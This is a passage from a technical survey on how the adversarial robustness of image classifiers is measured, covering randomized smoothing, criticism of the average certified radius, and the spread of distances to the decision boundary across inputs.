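*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same formula in reverse. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary must be about 0.23 away, since Φ(−2.33) is 0.01. In 3,072 dimensions this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. Even an error rate of one in a billion at the same noise level would put the boundary only 0.60 away.

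Real networks have curved boundaries, but the paper found that most of the distances it measured were close to what the error rate in noise would imply if the boundary were flat. It concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often networks fail on noisy images.

Fawzi and colleagues measured random noise and chosen perturbations on the same scale. They defined random-noise robustness as the largest radius at which a random point on the sphere around x has at most a given small probability of being labeled differently from x. For a linear classifier, they proved that the average of this radius exceeds E[ρ] by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension. With 3,072 dimensions and a 1% failure probability, the factor is between 17 and 38 by their theorem and about 24 by the flat-boundary formula.

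They then tested classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to have an L2 norm of 1:

| Classifier | Test error | Mean distance, chosen perturbation | Mean distance, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |

The linear classifier tolerated random noise almost as large as the image, but a chosen perturbation of 0.08 was enough to make it misclassify. The ratio of tolerated noise to chosen perturbation was about 12, as the formula predicts for 784 pixels. For the two curved classifiers, it was 11 and 10. The average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit was 0.72, so none of the three classifiers was close to the robustness that the data would allow.

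Perturbations can also be partly random and partly chosen, and an attacker gains a lot from controlling a small part of the noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who is limited to m randomly selected directions out of n but can choose the best perturbation within them. If the boundary is flat, this perturbation must be about √(n/m) times ρ(x) in length to cross it. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55 times ρ(x) for one random direction, but only ten times ρ(x) for 1% of the directions.

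Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared the two kinds of test on CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. For each image they drew 100 random perturbations that changed every pixel value by at most about 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Label correct under random changes | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On randomly changed images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
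| On adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The figures for random changes cover only the images that each network labelled correctly before any change. For about 90% of those images, the ordinary network stayed correct on at least 99 of the 100 random changes, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image.

Training on random changes improved robustness to random changes but not to attacks. Adversarial training improved both, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also provides robustness to random changes, but that training on random changes does not provide robustness to attacks.

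Random tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of detecting a failure that happens once in a billion tries. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates such small probabilities in stages. The method draws random perturbations, keeps the ones that come closest to changing the label, and generates new perturbations that come at least as close. It repeats this until the label changes, then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to get the estimate.

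If the method keeps a tenth of its samples at each stage and needs nine stages, it estimates that one in a billion inputs is adversarial. When the estimate falls below a preset threshold, the method stops and reports zero. That zero is a statistical estimate of how common adversarial examples are, so it doesn't prove that there are none.

### When an average is the right measure

Many systems face noise, bad lighting or worn sensors but no attacker. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications can accept some risk, provided the probability of failure is low enough. They find the distance to the nearest adversarial example unsatisfying for many applications because it gives little information about how common such examples are. Two inputs can be equally far from their nearest errors, yet one may have a single narrow region of errors nearby while the other has errors in half the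 surrounding directions. Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging a model, and worst-case robustness for security.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training classifiers to be robust to most perturbations, but not all. The aim is to keep more accuracy than adversarial training does, with less computation. This compromise makes sense for random disturbances, but an attacker will look for the perturbations that the classifier is not robust to.

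For random disturbances, the relevant average is the failure rate, and E[ρ] is not a reliable guide to that either. Each classifier in the following table has a flat boundary and a mean distance of about 2. The last column gives the average probability that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 flips the label:

| Distances to the boundary | Mean | Standard deviation | Inputs within 0.5 | Labels flipped by noise |
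|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.009 | 2.009 | 0 | 0% | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| From the two normal distributions | 2.017 | 0.97 | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 90% at 0.01, 10% at 20 | 2.009 | 6.0 | 90% | 44% |

Nearly all the flips come from inputs close to the boundary. Moving one input from a distance of 10 to 20 raises the mean distance as much as moving ten inputs from 0.01 to 1.01, but only the second change affects the errors.

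E[ρ] is better justified as a way to compare classifiers. Carlini and colleagues list the average or median smallest perturbation among the common definitions of robustness, and they give tracking progress toward human-level performance as one reason to measure robustness. Tracking progress doesn't require a guarantee that any particular input is safe. Fawzi and colleagues used the mean to compare what classifiers of similar accuracy had learned.

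If one classifier has a larger ρ than another at every input, its mean is larger too. A higher mean guarantees only that a larger share of inputs is safe at some radius, because the mean is the area under the survival curve. That radius may be far larger than any change an attacker would make. For example, the boundary at 0 has a mean of 2.009, higher than that of a classifier with every input at distance 1, but only because a tenth of the inputs for the boundary at 0 are still safe at radii between 1 and 20.

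## What happened when defences were ranked by their average certified radius?

Defences rose in the rankings by becoming more robust on images they already handled well, often while labelling fewer images correctly. From 2020, many researchers used average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the guaranteed distances, to compare defences based on randomized smoothing, a technique that gives robustness guarantees for networks too large for ordinary verifiers. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argued that the field should abandon ACR. They supported their argument by setting a record ACR with a method that deliberately neglects difficult images.

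### From noisy copies to a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any network f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a random noisy copy. If p is above 1/2, no perturbation with an L2 size below

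σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change g's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.6 guarantees a radius of 0.13, and a p of 0.9 guarantees 0.64.

If the boundary is flat, the formula from the previous section gives its distance from x as σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving x straight toward the boundary by a distance s lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above 1/2 until x reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case, so for any other f with the same p, the original label keeps its majority to at least the same distance from x. They also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

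Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

This takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. But the method works with any network, because the proof assumes nothing about f. With a 50-layer network and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

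The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n), because a label with that probability would still be given to all n copies one time in a thousand. For n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993, so no input can have a certified radius above 3.8σ, even if f is constant and the true distance is infinite.

### One score per defence

Researchers usually report *certified accuracy* at several radii. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. *MACER* added the average certified radius (ACR) in 2020 because, with only a curve of certified accuracy against radius, it is "hard to compare two models unless one is uniformly better". On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the network trained with MACER had higher certified accuracy than the one trained with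 SmoothAdv at radii up to 0.5, but lower at 0.75. MACER ranked higher by ACR, with 0.556 compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

The average certified radius (ACR) covers all test inputs, counting misclassified inputs and abstentions as zero. Each radius in the average is a lower bound on ρ(x) for the smoothed classifier, apart from a 0.1% risk of error in each certificate.

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported average certified radius (ACR), and seven based their claim on it alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

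### A high score for ignoring the input

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier which gives every input the same label can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always returns the most common one. It is then correct on at least 1/K of the inputs, and f gives the same label to every noisy copy. With n copies and a 0.1% risk of error, the ACR is at least

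σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)) / K

As n grows, 0.001^(1/n) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, so the ACR does too.

A constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its ACR is only 0.38 with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies to reach 0.844, the record that Sun and colleagues set at this noise level. Raising σ is a quicker way to increase the ACR, because noise has no effect on a constant classifier. At σ = 2.5, it would score 0.95 with the usual number of copies. Comparing defences at the same σ rules out this method, so the theorem does not mean that a constant classifier would have won the published rankings.

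With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary budgets. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a dataset split evenly between two classes, with σ = 1. One always returns the same label, so it is right on half the inputs. The other has p = 0.9 for the correct label on every input, so its smoothed version is always right. Their scores depend on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p = 0.9 on every input |
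|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies, the lower with 100 and the higher again with 200. Neither classifier changes between the rows, but more copies make the estimate of p more precise, which raises their ACRs by different amounts. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, because the other's ACR can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is 1.9.

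This is an extreme form of the two-group example from the previous section. The constant classifier's certificates are all valid, but it cannot tell the classes apart.

Ranking by certified accuracy does not favour the constant classifier in the same way. Its certified accuracy is 50% at every radius it can certify, and additional copies extend the range of radii without raising that percentage.

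### Where the extra radius comes from

The certified radius rises much faster with p when p is close to 1. At p = 0.5, an increase of 0.001 in p adds about 0.0025σ to the radius. At p = 0.999, the radius rises over a hundred times as fast, and the rate keeps growing as p approaches 1.

With 100,000 noisy copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, though f becomes correct on only nine more copies in every thousand. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds the same 0.7σ, but makes f correct on 760 more copies in every thousand and turns a wrong answer into a right one. Most of this second increase in p doesn't affect the radius, which stays at zero until p passes 1/2.

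The formula's steep rise is correct for a flat boundary, where moving p from 0.99 to 0.999 does require pushing the boundary that much farther away. The objection is that the average gives extra distance at an already safe input the same weight as distance at an input that had none. Sun and colleagues also point out that a larger reward does not make the improvement easier to achieve.

*MACER* had already reported that the steepness caused a problem in training. Training directly for a larger radius made the gradients explode when p was near 1, so the method stops rewarding an input once its radius passes a chosen limit.

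To test whether training methods favoured easy images, Sun and colleagues measured the size of each CIFAR-10 image's gradient, which shows how strongly the image influences the network's parameters during training. They called an image easy if p was above 0.5 and hard if it was below. With σ = 0.5, easy images had gradients on average 0.45 times as large as those of hard images under the baseline, Gaussian training, which simply fits the network to noisy copies of the training images. Under CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, they were 4.28 times as large. The ratio did not always rise with ACR, since a method called Consistency had a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

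### A record built on easy images

Sun and colleagues then tried to raise ACR on purpose by making three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded every image whose p was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
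- When random noise no longer fooled the network on an image, they searched for noise of the same length that did. This gave the network something to learn from even when p was almost 1.

The result was the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. At σ = 1, certified accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
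| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

The average certified radius rose by 58% compared with Gaussian training, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 9.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell by 4.7 points. The two methods have the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so the entire increase comes from larger radii. Measured by the area under the curves, roughly two-fifths of the increase comes from radii above 2.5, where the new network certifies fewer than one image in six.

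The network with the lower ACR is therefore the better choice against perturbations of size 0.25, but the other is better against perturbations of size 2, where it certifies more than three times as many images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier methods also raised certified accuracy at large radii, and write that the field has made real progress.

The loss at small radii depends on the amount of noise. At σ = 0.25, their method raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.564 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.3% to 76.6%, but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 66.7% to 69.1%. Most of the loss came from the search for damaging noise. When they only discarded and reweighted images, ACR still rose to 0.523 and certified accuracy rose at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by just 0.2 points, so neglecting hard training images did little harm in this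 case.

On ImageNet, their method recovered between 85% and 97% of the ACR that the best specialised methods had gained over Gaussian training. CAT-RS at σ = 1 was an exception to the general pattern. It matched Gaussian training on unaltered photographs, at 43.6%, and beat it at every other radius in the comparison. A method can therefore raise its ACR either by sacrificing hard images or by improving broadly, and only the curve shows which happened.

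### What a missing certificate means

At σ = 1, 58% of the CIFAR-10 test images count as zero in the record-setting network's average. Some of these zeros come from wrong labels and others from abstentions. Like the incomplete verifiers described earlier, Cohen and colleagues' method may fail to certify an input that has no adversarial example nearby.

One reason is that their sampling procedure tracks only the most common label. It makes the pessimistic assumption that all other votes go to a single rival, so it abstains whenever p is below 1/2. Their full theorem also uses the probability q of the runner-up and guarantees a radius of

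(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Suppose the correct label gets 45% of the votes and no other label gets more than 20%. The usual procedure returns no certificate, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that such cases matter more when σ is large, because heavy noise spreads the votes over more labels.

Certified inputs can also be more robust than their certificates indicate. If f is linear, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For other networks it gives the distance in the worst case consistent with p, and the real boundary may be farther away. Two defences with equal ACRs could therefore have different mean distances to the boundary, and a defence with a lower ACR than another could have a higher mean distance.

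### Replacing the score

Sun and colleagues recommend two alternatives. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level, they suggest trying several values of σ and reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius. This gives a curve that no longer depends on a single σ.

Under Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, the ACR rises from 0.486 at σ = 0.25 to 0.562 at σ = 0.5, then falls to 0.534 at σ = 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found a similar rise and fall and explained it geometrically. More noise allows larger certified radii, but it also shrinks narrow decision regions, because most noisy copies of a point in such a region land outside it. With enough noise, the region disappears and the smoothed classifier never returns that label there.

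When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test set, estimated with a large number of copies. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the network again. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 copies and 99% confidence, p must be at least about 0.81. Their network reaches that on 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% with the full number of copies.

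By this standard, one network is better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs has p above that threshold. Often neither network is better. At σ = 0.5, the network with the record ACR is the worst of those compared for thresholds below 0.75. ACR was adopted to avoid comparisons with no overall winner, but such a comparison is more informative here than a ranking that hides how the order changes with the threshold.

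Some researchers continued to use ACR. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) say it indicates "the overall robustness across the entire test set". They report a record ACR of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1, using 10,000 noisy copies of each digit. The largest possible radius is 3.2 with 10,000 copies and 3.8 with 100,000, so ACRs computed with these two sample sizes are not directly comparable. Their classifiers labelled about 95% to 96% of the unaltered digits correctly. Several older methods labelled about 99% correctly and also certified more digits at small radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses ACR as a main measure, alongside certified accuracy.

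Several papers from 2026 compare defences by certified accuracy instead of average certified radius. *CEAR* (2026), which combines several networks into one classifier, reports results over a range of radii and noise levels. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a single radius of 0.25. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy because it penalises wrong predictions as well as unstable ones. A classifier that always predicts the same class can still score well if nearly all the traffic belongs to that class, but its score cannot exceed that class's share of the traffic.

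The average is also still used under other names. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses ACR to mean certified accuracy at a given radius, but it selects noise levels partly by the area under the certified accuracy curve, which is the average certified radius.

Three of the four researchers who criticised ACR have since worked on the conflict between small and large radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed classifier to choose a suitable σ for each input. The guarantee holds only where both the chosen σ and the label are certified not to change, so the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They report certified accuracy radius by radius. In one experiment, the system chose between networks that specialise in small or large radii. The large-radius network came from the 2025 critique, and its training had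 favoured easy images.

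## How do the distances vary between inputs, and which summaries show it?

On a typical network, some inputs are many times farther from the decision boundary than others. This spread determines how many inputs are close to an adversarial example, but the mean distance and the average certified radius don't show it. The best measurements come from small digit classifiers, because a verifier can find the distance for each input almost exactly.

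### Twelve digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues call the distribution of distances over a set of inputs the *robustness distribution*. They measured it for twelve MNIST networks with ordinary training, using 100 training and 100 test images but leaving out any that a network misclassified. All distances are in L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The mean distance on training images ranged from 0.030 to 0.073. The paper also gives standard deviations for five of the networks:

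| Network | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The mean and the minimum distance rank these networks differently. The network net_256x2 has about half the mean distance of net_256x4, but its minimum distance is eleven times as large.

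Adversarial training can also raise the mean and minimum distances by different amounts. Relu_4_1024, which had the largest mean of the twelve networks, started with a mean of 0.073 and a minimum of 0.005. Training on examples from a single-step attack raised the mean to 0.244 and the minimum to 0.077. Training with a multi-step attack and larger perturbations gave a higher mean, 0.290, but a much lower minimum, 0.017. It also reduced accuracy on the training images to 78%, compared with 98% for the single-step version.

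### Log-normal or normal?

A quantity is *log-normal* if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Its values are always positive and mostly moderate, with a long tail of large ones. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distances are log-normal. The test compares the share of inputs below each distance with the share expected under a log-normal distribution, and rejects that distribution if the largest gap is too big. Of the twelve networks, only net_256x4 failed.

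Passing the test is weak evidence for a curve when there are only about 100 distances. At the usual 5% significance level, the standard test rejects a curve only if the predicted and measured shares of images below some distance differ by more than about 13 percentage points. If the curve predicts 5%, the measured share could be 18% and the curve would still pass. When researchers fit and test the curve on the same images, the limit should be about 9 points.

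The test reveals little about the smallest distances. For example, the network relu_9_200 passed, but its smallest distance was 0.003. A log-normal distribution with the network's mean and standard deviation would produce a value that small in fewer than one in ten thousand samples of this size. Either the network has more very vulnerable images than the distribution predicts, or the verifier ran out of time on the image with the smallest distance and recorded a value that is too low.

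When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images per network, the results no longer supported log-normality. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the distances are limited to fixed steps. The fixed steps may have contributed, but a larger sample should also make real departures from the log-normal curve easier to detect, so the curve is best treated as an approximation.

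In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) had reported normal distributions instead. They wanted to detect adversarial examples while a network is running by checking whether an input is unusually close to the boundary. For each of 34 networks, they took 100 correctly classified images and tested whether the distances were normally distributed, based on how lopsided the distribution was and how heavy its tails were. Using a p-value threshold of 0.05, they counted the distances as normal for 25 networks. But twelve of the p-values in their table are below 0.05, which leaves 22.

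The two papers also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used lower bounds from an incomplete verifier. Only one network was small enough for them to check the bounds against exact distances, and its non-zero bounds were between 44% and 100% of those distances. Both the bounds and the exact distances for that network failed the normality test.

A normal distribution cannot be exactly right, because distances are never negative. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the data would put about 3% of the images below zero for relu_9_200 and 9% for nn. The log-normal curve allows only positive distances, so it is more plausible. But with 100 images the test cannot reliably tell the two apart. For relu_9_200, the curves never differ by more than about 10 percentage points, which is less than the gap needed for rejection.

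The choice of curve matters most for the vulnerable inputs. For relu_9_200, the log-normal curve puts the 5% quantile, the distance that 95% of images exceed, at about 0.028, while the normal curve puts it at about 0.010.

For adversarially trained networks, the results depend on the dataset. On test images, seven of the eight MNIST networks trained this way failed the log-normal test. Most of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks with valid tests passed, but the CIFAR-10 tests used only 17 to 25 images each, and with 20 images a gap of almost 30 points still passes. Adversarial training may not be the only reason for the failures, since two convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training also failed.

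### Two networks with the same mean

If distances are roughly log-normal, two numbers describe them: the mean m and the log-scale spread s, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance. The median is m·exp(−s²/2). A normal variable has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so

5% quantile = m · exp(−s²/2 − 1.645s)

Suppose two networks both have a mean distance of 0.04, but one has a spread of 0.4 and the other a spread of 1.0:

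| | Spread 0.4 | Spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Median | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| 5% quantile | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Inputs within 0.01 of the boundary | 0.05% | 19% |
| Inputs farther than 0.08 from the boundary | 2.7% | 12% |

An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 succeeds on about one input in 2,000 for the first network, but on almost one in five for the second. A few inputs very far from the boundary offset this in the second network's mean distance. The second network has the higher share of robust inputs at every radius above about 0.049.

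If their distances are log-normal, the five networks with published standard deviations have log-scale spreads between 0.39 and 0.66. At a mean of 0.04, the smallest spread would give a 5% quantile of about 0.020, and the largest would give about 0.011. These quantiles differ by nearly a factor of two despite the equal means, though the difference is smaller than in the example.

### Which inputs are close to the boundary?

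An image that is easy to attack on one network may be hard to attack on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by distance for each of the twelve networks and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over all pairs of networks was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. Networks with similar designs tended to have more similar rankings. The highest correlation on training images was 0.82, between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, and the lowest was 0.18, between relu_4_1024 and a network called "net".

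For each network, the distances on training and test images had similar distributions, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the lower agreement on test images does not mean that the networks were less robust there. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes different networks similarly robust on the particular images they all learned from.

Vulnerability also depends on the class. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) measured distances for 100 training and 100 test images of each digit on three of the twelve networks. On test images, the distances differed significantly for 33 of the 45 pairs of digits on "net", 36 on relu_4_1024 and 38 on net_256x4. If the digits were equally robust, chance would produce two or three such differences per network.

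Some digits are much easier to attack than others, even though the network "net" correctly labels between 97% and 99% of the test images of every digit, so ordinary accuracy does not show these differences. One network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit, so a better overall distribution does not guarantee better protection for the class that matters most. The larger sample also showed a significant difference between training and test images for "net", which the first study, with 100 of each, did not find.

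The study also separated the distances by the wrong label that the attack produces. This matters when some mistakes are more harmful than others. A car that reads a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign is in more danger than one that reads it as 120 km/h. For images of the same digit, the distance to the nearest image that the network gives a particular wrong label often had a significantly different distribution depending on that label, such as 0 or 4 for images of a 9. Pointwise robustness is the smallest of these distances, so it does not show how far away the most harmful mistake is.

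### Frequency and severity

The adversarial frequency of Bastani and colleagues counts the inputs within a cutoff ε, and their adversarial severity averages the distances of those inputs:

frequency = P(ρ ≤ ε)

severity = E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε]

A smaller severity is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer. The name suggests the opposite, and some later papers define the term differently. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) credits it to Bastani and colleagues but defines it as the expected distance over all inputs, with no cutoff, which is the expected robustness. The two definitions can give very different values. For the digit classifier LeNet, with a cutoff of 20 grey levels, the severity was 12.4. But 93% of the digits had measured distances above 20, so the mean over all digits is at least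 19.5.

Retraining LeNet cut its frequency from 7.15% to 5.03%, but its severity also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7 grey levels, which counts as worse. Severity may have fallen because inputs that move past the cutoff drop out of its average.

Of the 10,000 test digits, 715 were within the cutoff before retraining and 503 afterwards. Suppose 212 digits, whose average distance was 14.1 before retraining, moved past the cutoff and the other 503 stayed where they were. The severity would then fall from 12.4 to 11.7, although no digit had become less robust. The paper does not report the changes for individual digits, so some may in fact have become less robust.

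Combining the two numbers solves the problem. Inputs within the cutoff contribute their own distances, and every other input contributes ε:

E[min(ρ, ε)] = frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε

This is the capped mean from earlier sections, and it cannot fall when every distance stays the same or grows. For LeNet it rises from 19.46 to 19.58 grey levels. For a CIFAR-10 network that Bastani and colleagues also retrained, the frequency fell only from 61.5% to 59.6%, but the severity improved from 2.82 to 3.88 and the capped mean rose from 9.4 to 10.4. Most of that gain came from inputs that stayed within the cutoff, so the frequency does not reflect it.

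Frequency and severity both depend on a chosen cutoff. Neither describes the distances beyond it or how the distances below it are spread. For example, a severity of 10 could mean that every vulnerable input is at distance 10, or that half are at 1 and half at 19.

### Robustness curves

A curve removes the need to choose a single cutoff. Risse and colleagues plot a *robustness curve*, which shows the share of inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable at each radius ε. It is the complement of the survival curve, with misclassified inputs assigned a distance of zero.

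When two curves cross, the better network depends on the radius. Risse and colleagues found this for small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers, which other researchers had trained with different defences. The table gives the share of test images that were misclassified or that an attack could change within each L∞ radius:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
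| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Training with a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at a radius of one pixel step, third at four steps and last at eight. A paper that reported only one of these radii could have presented adversarial training as the best or the worst of the four. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two sets of radii with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one is better at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

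These curves come from attacks, so the true error rates may be higher, and by different amounts for different networks. The comparison of the digit classifiers uses a verifier instead. On the first 100 training images, "net" was robust at a radius of 0.012 for every image it classified correctly, while relu_4_1024 was robust for 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. With 1,000 images, the gap narrowed at 0.012 (94.8% and 93.9%) but widened at 0.04 (40.4% and 71.9%). The advantage of relu_4_1024 at 0.04 is therefore well established, but the advantage of "net" at 0.012 may be negligible.

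The shape of a curve can also show that a defence is overfitted to the radius at which it is tested. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1 on digits and on pictures of clothing. The slope of both curves changed at about 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundary just past this radius for many inputs, which improves robust accuracy at 0.1 but adds little protection against larger changes.

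A robustness curve requires a distance for every input, and when two curves cross, they don't rank the classifiers overall. The curves also depend on the norm, and even for two linear classifiers they may cross in one norm but not in another. Nor does a curve show which inputs are vulnerable, since two networks can have identical curves even if one is weak on 3s and the other on 8s.

### A low quantile with error bars

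Kielhöfer and colleagues wanted a single number that describes the most vulnerable inputs. Their *robustness margin* is the σ-quantile of the distances for correctly classified inputs. With σ = 0.05, 95% of these inputs have distances above the margin. The user chooses σ as an acceptable failure rate instead of choosing a radius, and they argue that engineers outside the field are more familiar with failure rates.

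Two methods give a confidence interval for the margin. The first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the measured distances and uses the fact that the number of inputs below the true 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. With 100 inputs, that number is between 2 and 10 about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest.

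This method needs a reasonably large sample. With 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance that none of them is below the true quantile, and then even the smallest distance is too large to serve as the lower end of the interval. The interval would contain the true value only about 63% of the time. Reducing the chance of this error to 2.5% requires at least 72 inputs, or at least 3,688 for a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 5%.

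The second method assumes that the distances are log-normal and calculates the interval from the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. It uses all the distances, including those far from the quantile, so it needs fewer inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the two methods on three digit classifiers by repeatedly drawing samples from about 1,000 measured distances. The log-normal method needed about 100 inputs to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the first method needed at least 200.

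One of the three networks was net_256x4, the one that had failed the log-normal test. The log-normal method still gave intervals consistent with that network's measured 5% quantile. This is encouraging for σ = 0.05, but it does not show that the method works for much smaller failure rates, where the result depends more on the assumed shape.

The margin changed the ranking of the networks. In the earlier measurements, relu_4_1024 had a mean distance of 0.073 on training images and "net" had only 0.042, but the two were tied at the 5% quantile. The network net_256x4 had a mean of 0.072 but ranked below both at that quantile. The mean therefore shows a large advantage for relu_4_1024 over "net" that does not exist among the most vulnerable inputs.

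The tie depends on leaving out misclassified digits. If each counted as a distance of zero, the 5% quantile would fall to zero for relu_4_1024, which misclassifies 5.9% of the test digits, but stay above zero for "net", which misclassifies fewer than 5%.

The margin also does not show how close the remaining inputs are to the boundary. With σ = 0.05, one input in twenty can lie at any distance below the margin.

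### Weighting inputs by difficulty

Giraudon and colleagues wanted a score that, unlike the mean, does not depend on how many easy and difficult inputs a test set contains. They divide each distance by a measure of how easy the input is for the network, and average the results.

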